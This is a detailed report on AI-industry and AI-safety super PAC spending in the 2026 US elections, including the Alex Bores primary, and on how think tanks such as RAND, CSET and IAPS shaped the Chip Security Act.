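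Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. The election had also produced a friendlier president and Congress, so the law doesn't prove that the threat worked, but lobbyists on the other side thought it had. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

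### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a Democratic state legislator and former software worker, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. While drafting it, he dropped a requirement for outside audits that the industry particularly disliked. The bill passed both chambers by large margins in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after securing weaker reporting duties and lower fines. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This*.

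In the autumn of 2025 Bores entered the race to succeed retiring Representative Jerry Nadler in a wealthy, safely Democratic district in Manhattan. Leading the Future named him its first target in November. It later supported the amended RAISE Act but kept opposing Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, according to CNBC.

The choice of this race makes more sense as deterrence than as an attempt to keep a vote for regulation out of Congress. The favourite, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Public First's Brad Carson said before the vote that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and "We win either way", according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. The race suited deterrence because the district is full of journalists and prominent people, Bores was one of many candidates, and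 he would probably have lost anyway.

#### The advertisements

Think Big's first advertisement, in December 2025, was about AI. It claimed that the RAISE Act would "CRUSH innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also linked Bores to effective altruism, the movement whose donors funded much early work on AI risk, and showed Bankman-Fried, a funder of the movement who was later convicted of fraud, in prison clothes. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto told Scola that he wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem. The advertisement contradicts the *Effective Altruism Forum* post *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, which says that the attack advertisements did not mention AI safety.

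The network spent almost $120,000 on that advertisement and at least $326,000 on the next one, which was about immigration, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Bores had worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data analysis company under contract to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The advertisement accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". It appeared in January, when ICE raids and killings by federal agents in Minneapolis were leading the news. Vlasto told Scola that the subject was "potent" in a Democratic primary and that his group would run whatever campaign was most effective.

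Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter and said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it. City & State confirmed that his time there overlapped with the contract, and noted that the controversy over it had begun well before he left. The evidence does not support the claim that he built technology for ICE, though critics could fairly ask why he stayed so long.

The attack was also awkward for Leading the Future because Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir and a Trump supporter, was one of its reported backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, not to Think Big. The network can make that distinction because the two groups are separate partisan affiliates.

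Bores's supporters focused their advertisements on the attacks against him. Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, began with $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Its advertisement said that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat and were targeting Bores because he had stood up to them. In June, Guardrails Alliance paid for two videos with nearly the same message. The pro-regulation side could mention AI openly in this race because its story was about rich people attacking a local politician and did not depend on voters caring about audits or incident reports.

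#### The money

Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports how much the main AI super PACs spent. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives the figure for Lasher, and Wimbish gives the figure for Guardrails Alliance.

| Super PAC | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | For Bores | More than $13 million |
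| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, funded largely by AI workers | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $250,000 in its first purchase |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Lasher | $10 million |

Public First spent an estimated $12 million to $13 million supporting Bores. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put the total for all the groups supporting him at more than $18 million, Transformer put it at more than $19 million, and Leading the Future put it at $21 million. On any of these estimates, his supporters outspent Think Big by more than two to one.

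In early June, Transformer's tracker showed $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. About 70% of the money supporting him therefore came in the last three weeks, after Think Big had been attacking him for six months.

Bores's rivals also used the support against him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores he was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress. Carson told Brown and colleagues that Public First was not simply Anthropic's tool and had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before the company gave anything.

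Because DREAM NYC supports only Bores, people may suspect it of coordinating with his campaign. It had raised $1.2 million by 3 June, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Counting earlier gifts listed by Transformer, about $790,000 of that came from Daniel Ziegler, a researcher at Anthropic. Another $200,000 came from an OpenAI employee. An individual could give Bores's own campaign no more than $3,500 for the primary.

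AI company employees also gave more than $450,000 directly to the campaign, so the campaign and DREAM NYC had similar donors. That is legal, and there seems to be no public evidence that the two planned advertisements together. But DREAM NYC eventually spent about twice what it had raised by 3 June, so voters probably could not see who had funded about half of its spending.

#### The result and the arguments about it

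In March each network gave Transformer a poll favorable to its side. Public First's poll showed Bores narrowly in first place with 20%. Leading the Future's put him at 11%, behind Schlossberg and George Conway, a prominent Trump critic, and put Lasher at 6%. Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores received 35%, Schlossberg 11%, the health activist Nina Schwalbe 7% and Conway 6%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

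Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money the AI safety movement could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that politicians no longer feared Leading the Future after the race. Kovacevich thought Carson and Calvin were making excuses for an embarrassing loss, and told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and its election-night statement referred to "strong and smart guardrails" without naming Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher wanted a moratorium on building data centres. But Bores had co-sponsored a one-year state moratorium,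 so he and Lasher were closer on this issue than Ball implied.

Calvin also claims that the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% on the day before the vote. But Lasher's also rose, from 61% to 68%, as the other candidates faded. Bores had also received some $19 million in support by then. The attacks made him famous and brought him allies, but they may have lost him votes among Democrats who disliked Palantir. The margin was four points, so nobody can say whether he would have won without them.

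The campaign had mixed results as a deterrent. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who works on technology, told Scola during the race that the threat was "terrifying" but had made legislators like her help one another more. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after openly criticising AI super PACs. In Manhattan, a target of the industry lost, but he nearly won and received more than twice as much help as opposition.

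Jobs and Democracy's $13 million for Bores equals about 44% of all the outside money Public First's super PACs had received by the end of September. The network could defend a few candidates on that scale, but not everyone who sponsors an AI bill, so the next target could not count on as much help.

### Disputes over whom to support

Scott Wiener, who wrote the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was also running for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future could have opposed him too as a warning to other politicians, but according to Transformer, Bores was the only candidate it had opposed as of late June. A possible reason is that California's top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, which makes a well-known politician hard to eliminate in the primary. A failed attack would have made the warning less credible.

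Public First made a more conventional choice in supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million to protect her in a primary, which she won. Axios reported that the first count put her ahead by little more than 1,000 votes. The spending could have decided a race that close, so it may have achieved more than the $13 million did in Manhattan.

Public First Action's Republican choices are harder to reconcile with its programme. Defending Our Values, its Republican super PAC, spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz in Texas, whose website called for stronger controls on chip exports and better security at AI laboratories, aims that many safety advocates share. It also spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, who told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework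 would override the kind of state laws that Public First Action wants to protect. Safety supporters can reasonably object that their side paid to elect someone who might vote to remove the only binding rules that exist.

Carson's general answer is that AI safety has supporters in both parties and that preemption would be natural as part of a "comprehensive federal approach", as he told CNBC. Any bill also needs some Republican votes in the Senate, and a group that helps only Democrats will have trouble getting them. This is a good reason to support Republicans like De La Cruz, but a weaker one for supporting Mealer, unless Public First has reason to think she would insist on strong federal rules in exchange for preemption.

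Some progressives also distrust Public First because Anthropic backs it. Green told Wimbish that Anthropic "doesn't have clean hands" when it warns voters about big AI companies. Guardrails Alliance draws its support from teachers' unions, the Working Families Party and individual tech workers, which makes its message more credible but leaves it with much less money.

In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in spending against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The group's most contentious choice was to oppose the third, Democratic Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, who faced Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist.

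Democrats had grounds to object. Money spent on Gomez's safely Democratic seat could not help the party win the House, and attacking him may alienate colleagues whose votes the group will need. The spending also punished him for outside help that he could not legally control. The group would presumably reply that industry support has to carry a political risk in both parties, or Democrats will have no reason to refuse it. Gomez lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, after Guardrails Alliance had spent more than $1 million against him. His loss gives Democrats who accept the industry's support a reason to worry too, though his left-wing challenger in Los Angeles had plenty of other ways to win votes.

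## What the 2026 election spending achieved

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's in November 2026. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit carried a syndicated count a few days after the vote. Two races were still uncalled, so its final win rate is between 85% and 90%. One of them was Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, which the political scientist Jake Grumbach thought on 5 November that Democrats looked increasingly likely to win, according to The New Republic's *Transcript*. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won, a rate of 59%.

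### What each network spent

Published totals for the same network differ by tens of millions of dollars because they count different things. Sledge found from FEC records that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent a combined $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million for Leading the Future, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* gives a later count from FEC records.

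| Count | What it covers | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, to 26 October | Direct spending on congressional races | About $35 million | About $24 million |
| PaidForPolitics, to 11 November | Independent expenditures and gifts to campaigns, without transfers to other committees | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | Midterm spending of all kinds, apparently; the Public First figure is the group's own | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |

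The PaidForPolitics count leaves out about $36 million of Public First's figure. Public First transferred $3 million of this to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. Much of the rest is probably spending by the nonprofit, Public First Action, on issue advertisements, polling and staff, which it does not have to report to the FEC.

The $63 million is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ban on using its gifts in elections. Other donors had given at most about $60 million by the end of June, or only $40 million if Scripps News is right that half the group's money came from Anthropic. So either the group raised much more after June, or the $63 million includes issue campaigns that the group does not count as election spending.

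Leading the Future's gap is about $18 million. PaidForPolitics does not include Building the Future's $2.5 million. The network also spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and the FEC does not collect reports on state races. Build American AI's issue campaigns may explain some of the rest. The $54 million may also include some of the lead committee's transfers to the other super PACs, which had not spent all of that money.

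Public First outspent Leading the Future according to the networks' published totals, but in FEC records Leading the Future spent about a third more. Public First spent $15.0 million, more than half of its FEC-recorded total, on Alex Bores's primary in Manhattan. It spent about $12 million on all other candidates, compared with almost $28 million from Leading the Future.

The two sides are roughly equal when their allies are included. CNBC counted $39 million from all the groups that favour stronger safeguards by 20 October and about $34 million from Leading the Future, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. These figures cover only federal races. In August, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that another $20 million or more of AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone into state races.

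### Safe seats and contested seats

A network can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half its money went to the losing side.

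Leading the Future's races can be sorted the same way. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, lists 16 competitive November races with crypto or AI money in them. She counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party. Leading the Future had backed a candidate in five of the 16. Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles. The fifth race, Jay Feely's in Arizona, was too close to call on 4 November.

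| Leading the Future's candidates | Backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| In competitive November races | 5 | 0 or 1 |
| In all other races | 43 | 40 to 42 |
| Total | 48 | 41 to 43 |

The network's overall success rate of at least 85% therefore reflects a rate of at least 93% in the easier races and at most 20% in the hard ones. Backing 50 more safe incumbents at $10,000 each would have raised the overall rate above 90% without changing anything else.

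By late October, only 31% of Leading the Future's general-election spending had gone to races that the ratings site FiftyPlusOne considered competitive. PaidForPolitics found that, in called races, 69% of the super PAC's general-election money had backed winners and 31% had backed losers. The two calculations use different dates and ratings, but the results are roughly what would be expected if nearly all the money in safe races had backed winners and nearly all the money in competitive races had backed losers.

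Public First had a stake in three of White's 16 races and got the result it wanted in two. It spent about $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, who lost to Manny Rutinel, an architect of that state's AI law, and $263,000 in the primary supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won. It failed in Alabama, where it had put $960,000 into Rhett Marques's primary. It also spent nearly $1.6 million helping Scott Singer win the Republican nomination in Florida's 25th district, but he lost to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in the Democratic primary. Public First's win rate was lower partly because it was willing to enter difficult races and partly because it chose some of the Republicans it supported poorly.

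Sorting by November ratings is unfair to both networks in that a seat that is safe in November may have had a close primary, and both networks put most of their money into primaries. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it concentrated on primaries because money there does more to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI. This is plausible for an open seat with several unknown candidates, but much less so for an incumbent such as Joseph Morelle of New York, on whom the network spent $923,000.

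### South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina

Leading the Future spent more in South Carolina than on any other general-election race. American Mission spent $2.3 million on Graham, a Republican senator in a heavily Republican state, and Building the Future spent the other $2.5 million. Graham got 46.5% of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and lost to Annie Andrews. The network had announced in September that it would support Republican Senate candidates in four states that usually elect Republicans by wide margins, so it probably expected another easy win.

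In Montana, American Mission spent $590,000 for Flint, while Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him. White lists Leading the Future's $509,000 for Buckhout, however, as primary spending, and it got her the nomination. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, and the incumbent Democrat, Don Davis, kept his seat.

Republicans did badly almost everywhere, which makes it hard to credit Guardrails Alliance with these two defeats or to blame them on the industry's unpopularity. Adam Bonica, another political scientist, told The New Republic that nobody had predicted so large a Democratic wave, and Grumbach attributed it mainly to President Trump's unpopularity and good Democratic candidates. Republicans also lost the Senate race in Texas, where White records crypto spending but none by AI groups. Leading the Future's losses show that its spending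 wasn't enough to save Republicans in a very bad year, but they are poor evidence that its support hurt them.

### Whether the advertising moved votes

Field experiments suggest that neither network should have expected much from the general election. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends mail or canvassers to a random selection of voters, and researchers compare those voters' choices with everyone else's. The average effect on candidate choice was zero. Contact did have an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect, but it faded. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures.

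Few of those experiments tested television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examined general elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighbouring counties that received different advertisements because they were in different television markets. It found that airing more advertisements than an opponent wins votes, mostly by persuading voters rather than by raising turnout. The effect is much larger for lower offices than for the presidency, presumably because voters know less about the candidates for those offices.

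The two studies' findings on general elections conflict, but together they suggest that money is best spent in low-profile races, especially primaries, where voters know little about the candidates. The networks did roughly that. By CNBC's count, about 74% of AI groups' federal spending went to primaries, and by Sledge's, only 5% of the two main networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The effect of spending also depends on how far one side outspends the other, so some of the money cancels out when both networks advertise in the same race, as they did in Manhattan.

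The networks probably changed a few primary results, though it is hard to say which. The most likely case is Valerie Foushee's very narrow win in North Carolina, where Public First supported her. A few seats out of 535 would rarely decide a vote in Congress, so if election money matters for AI policy, it must do so mostly by changing the behaviour of people who would have held office anyway.

### Whether it buys access

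Kalla and Broockman tested one such effect directly in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A liberal campaigning group, CREDO Action, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill. All these members had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose a third of the offices to be told this, and the requests to the others described the members only as constituents.

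The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to take part 12.5% of the time when the meeting request mentioned donations, and 2.4% of the time when it did not. Counting other senior policy staff as well, known donors got a meeting three to four times as often as visitors whose donations were not mentioned. The offices told about the donations were chosen at random, so nothing else about the visitors can explain the difference.

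The percentages for members and chiefs of staff rest on very few meetings, about eight among the informed offices and three among the rest, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The experiment also measured meetings, not votes or amendments. Its donors were ordinary local contributors, whereas a super PAC's backers may have spent $1 million on a member's last race. That probably buys at least as much attention as a few hundred dollars, but nobody has tested this. In AI politics, the closest match to the experiment's donors is the ordinary company PAC, which gives directly to campaigns. PaidForPolitics lists $893,000 from Google's PAC and $62,000 from Anthropic's.

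Both networks have spent money supporting people who will work on AI policy. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, reports that members of the House Democrats' AI commission received outsized support from the industry's super PACs. Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, co-chairs the commission. The pattern would look the same whether the groups were buying influence over the commission or simply preferred legislators who were already interested in AI.

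Access to lawmakers helps a group more when it wants to stop a bill than when it wants to pass one. After the election, Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future urged the other side to build a broad coalition, saying that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Preempting state laws also takes 60 votes, so access alone will not get Leading the Future the national framework it wants.

### Beneficiaries who went their own way

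Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship. He then endorsed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose.

Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, received $1.1 million in support and afterwards called for "federal guardrails". AI could cure cancer, he said, "but it could also destroy our kids". He is a weaker example of a defector than Donalds, though some coverage treats him as one. Leading the Future says it wants a federal framework too, and McAdams did not say whether his guardrails should override state law. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received almost $600,000 in support, also said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's own message.

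The winning candidates Public First backed have so far stayed closer to its programme. Foushee promised to demand federal transparency and accountability for generative AI. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. These members probably held such views before Public First spent anything, and supporting regulation is easy while it is popular. Their votes on a bill that party leaders or local employers oppose will be a better test.

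### Whether it frightened anyone

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told Wired that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into keeping quiet about AI safety. If so, the election results weakened the threat. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to be "much more frightened" of being at odds with voters than of the industry's money. Bores told Sledge that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

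All three oppose the industry and have reason to say that nobody should fear it. The loss of donors is more persuasive evidence, because it makes a threat to spend heavily in the next election less credible. Greg Brockman withdrew, and Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named funders, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

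Fairshake's example is also less of a deterrent than it was. After Sherrod Brown, its most famous target, was defeated in 2024, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". But Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White argues that legislators now have much less to fear. However, 2026 was an exceptionally good year for Democrats, and a legislator thinking about 2028 cannot count on another. Few legislators would want $64 million spent against them, even if they expected to win.

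Public statements also tend to understate fear, since legislators who have been frightened off a subject do not usually say so. The evidence would be bills that nobody introduced or sections that sponsors quietly dropped, and those can have many causes. Leading the Future clearly failed to silence the issue, but it may have made some members more cautious.

### Public opinion and the exit polls

Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI will do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. Before the election, 52% of registered voters surveyed by CNBC wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted development to continue. On election day, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

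The public therefore clearly favoured regulation, but these polls cannot show that the issue decided many congressional races. Voters readily tell exit pollsters that an issue mattered to them, and most of those who did would have voted for the same party anyway. The city votes are better evidence of what people will vote for, but only on data centres.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, thinks the industry's super PACs pulled back after the primaries because of public hostility. He told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future did hold back money, and its network had about $34 million in cash shortly before the election. But hostility to the industry wouldn't explain why Public First, whose position is popular, spent even less on the general election. The low return on advertising in general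 elections would explain both networks' restraint.

Public opinion seems to have influenced what politicians were willing to say more than money did. Donalds accepted the industry's help and then sided with voters, and dozens of Democrats won on platforms critical of technology companies. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, describes AI as a rare issue on which voters of both parties want regulation (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Money may have more influence on the details of legislation, because voters can tell whether a member supports "guardrails", but few will find out how that member voted on the wording of a preemption clause.

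### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign and has about $30 million left. That would pay for most of another effort the size of its 2026 one, at least based on FEC records, but a larger effort would need new donors or more money from Andreessen and Horowitz.

Public First wants to make AI a leading issue in 2028, according to a memo described in the Russian-language article *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech*. It intends to work on races for president, both chambers of Congress, governor, attorney general and state legislatures. In 2027, it aims for federal AI legislation that leaves states free to write their own rules. The memo calls Leading the Future's midterm results a serious failure but warns supporters to expect more industry campaigns. Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose industry-backed candidates.

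Other groups are preparing too. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation that spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation, is spending an initial $1.1 million on research into how to talk to voters about AI. Anthropic is starting a "presidential engagement" programme to advise candidates in both parties on AI policy (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort*). This would let the company present its views to a future president without donating to a campaign.

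The Democratic National Committee may complicate the super PACs' usual methods. In November it presented a rule requiring presidential candidates who want to join its debates to pledge to denounce certain advertisements that super PACs or 501(c)(4)s run for them or against their primary rivals, according to Libnanews' *Primazia democrática de 2028*. The committee cannot stop outside groups from advertising, and its rule exempts advertisements that deal only with a policy, so either network could still campaign on AI throughout the primaries as long as its advertisements left out the Democratic candidates.

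## How think tanks turn research into legislation

Think tanks work out many of the details of what a federal AI law would require, because few congressional offices have staff who can. For example, a bill against chip smuggling needs a way to check where a chip is, and a bill on audits needs a definition of an audit.

The process usually starts when a funder such as Coefficient Giving makes a grant to a think tank. The think tank's researchers publish a report and brief the congressional staff who cover the subject. A committee may then invite one of the researchers to testify. Staff turn the recommendations into bill text, and if the bill stalls, its sponsor can offer it as an amendment to a larger one. Some ideas skip steps, and most never become law.

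### Helping people who already agree

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already share their goals, rather than sceptics, and have good reason to. In their theory, these allies lack the time to pursue those goals, so lobbyists give them research, political intelligence and labour. The theory also covers think tanks, although tax law doesn't count much of their work as lobbying.

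Legislators care about many subjects and have too few staff hours for all of them. Suppose a researcher saves an office ten hours by writing a speech on AI. The office can spend those hours on anything, so if it normally gives AI a tenth of its time, it will probably spend about one of them on AI and the rest on other subjects.

Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying works more like a matching grant. A researcher can't introduce a bill or negotiate with other members, so a member's office has to do some of the work itself. Suppose a think tank adds half an hour of help for every hour the office spends on an AI bill. An office that spends 60 hours gets 30 hours of help, and one that spends none gets nothing. A think tank with few researchers should therefore send them to its strongest allies, especially committee chairs and party leaders, who can achieve more with the same effort.

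This theory explains several facts that are hard to explain with other theories. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, but they would concentrate on undecided legislators if they bought votes or changed minds. PACs also give mainly to members who already agree with them, and the typical gift was well under $1,000 when Hall and Deardorff wrote. Vote-buying also doesn't explain why members invite think tanks such as the Cato Institute to testify, since few think tanks have a PAC or a large membership. Hall and Miler later applied the theory to oversight, in which lobbyists help individual legislators challenge federal agencies' decisions.

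The theory describes a tendency, as its authors accept. Other studies have found that lobbyists also target undecided legislators, and legislators do change their minds. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that frontier models had him "freaked out" and called for regulation. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that a year later, as co-chair of the House AI Task Force, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down. He said he would need to know "the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop" before legislating. IBM and Meta were then leading a lobbying campaign against strict rules, but he may simply have found the case for such rules weak.

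When an office moves hours to an AI bill because a researcher has offered free help, a lower priority gets less time. Critics of AI safety groups made a version of this complaint in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would get "one shot" at AI and use it on speculative catastrophes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried about neglect of bias, misinformation and privacy. They were right that these subjects compete for staff time. But the office's lowest priority may have nothing to do with AI, so the help could just as easily have taken time from a bill on crop prices.

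### The think tanks and their funders

RAND is by far the largest think tank in this field, and AI is a small part of its work. It does research for federal agencies, and its experts often testify. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and research it initiated itself, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Federal agencies supplied about 71%, contributions and foundations 19%, and companies less than 1%. Its donors include Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much work on AI risk. They also include the Charles Koch Foundation and Stand Together Trust, another part of Koch's philanthropic network, although Politico named Koch as a participant in the campaign against strict AI rules. RAND lists everyone who gave at least $100,000 but not how much each gave.

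The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, specialises in data about technology and China. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave CSET $55 million before it launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and was still supplying almost all of its money in 2023. CSET's list of its 2025 donors (CSET, 2026) shows that Google's charity, Google.org, and an individual, Craig Falls, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave between $100,000 and $1 million, Apple less than $100,000 and Nvidia less than $15,000. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, though CSET may still have been spending earlier grants from it.

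CSET staff testified to House and Senate committees in 2025 and briefed congressional staff. The centre says its study of nearly 3,000 Chinese defence contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports. Nvidia is unlikely to have funded that work, because it wants to sell more chips abroad.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is much smaller than RAND and works almost entirely on AI. It develops technical ideas to the point where officials could use them. In April 2025 it received $11.5 million for two years of general support on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That is about $5.75 million a year, or a little over 1% of RAND's revenue. IAPS published eight major reports in 2025 and hired ten people.

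The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a defence think tank that has done much of the early work on controlling AI chips. Open Philanthropy has given it several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. CNAS says it has a broad range of funders and takes no institutional positions, so Scharre's recommendation was his own. The Institute for Progress, which studies innovation policy, explains technical issues to legislators and journalists. One of its fellows, Tao Burga, also co-wrote a CNAS primer on securing the chip supply chain.

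Think tanks that favour lighter regulation do the same kind of work for members of Congress who want fewer rules. They include the libertarian Cato Institute, which Charles Koch helped to found in the 1970s, the centre-right R Street Institute and the newer Abundance Institute. A think tank's general view of regulation doesn't determine its position on every bill. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, campaigned for the chip bill that IAPS had helped to inspire.

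### From a report to the Chip Security Act

That bill is one of the easier ones to trace. In January 2024 CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, which described how features on a chip could help enforce export rules. One was location verification, a check on the chip's actual location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* then focused on this feature and assessed whether it could be built.

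The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loses track of chips once exporters ship them. A smuggler can set up a shell company in Malaysia, import the chips legally, relabel them and send them on to China. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) reports that CNAS estimated about 100,000 controlled chips reached China illegally in 2024, though the true figure could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million.

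Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate chips because the signals often don't reach inside data centres, and IAPS notes that a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS recommends timing the chip's replies instead. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that proves its identity, and the server measures the round-trip time.

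Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which cuts the distance to 1,000 kilometres. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than light allows. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would fail this test if its owner had said it was in Malaysia.

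The system would have to allow for the slowness of ordinary internet traffic, and a well-equipped adversary could exploit that margin by using private fibre lines. IAPS thinks the method would still deter most smugglers. It estimated that a software version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, though that seems to cover only showing that chips aren't in restricted countries. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS has also estimated that a system covering the world's main data centres would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is still very little compared with the value of the chips.

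Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga and three colleagues introduced a House version six days later. The House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on controlled chips before export, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate". Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted.

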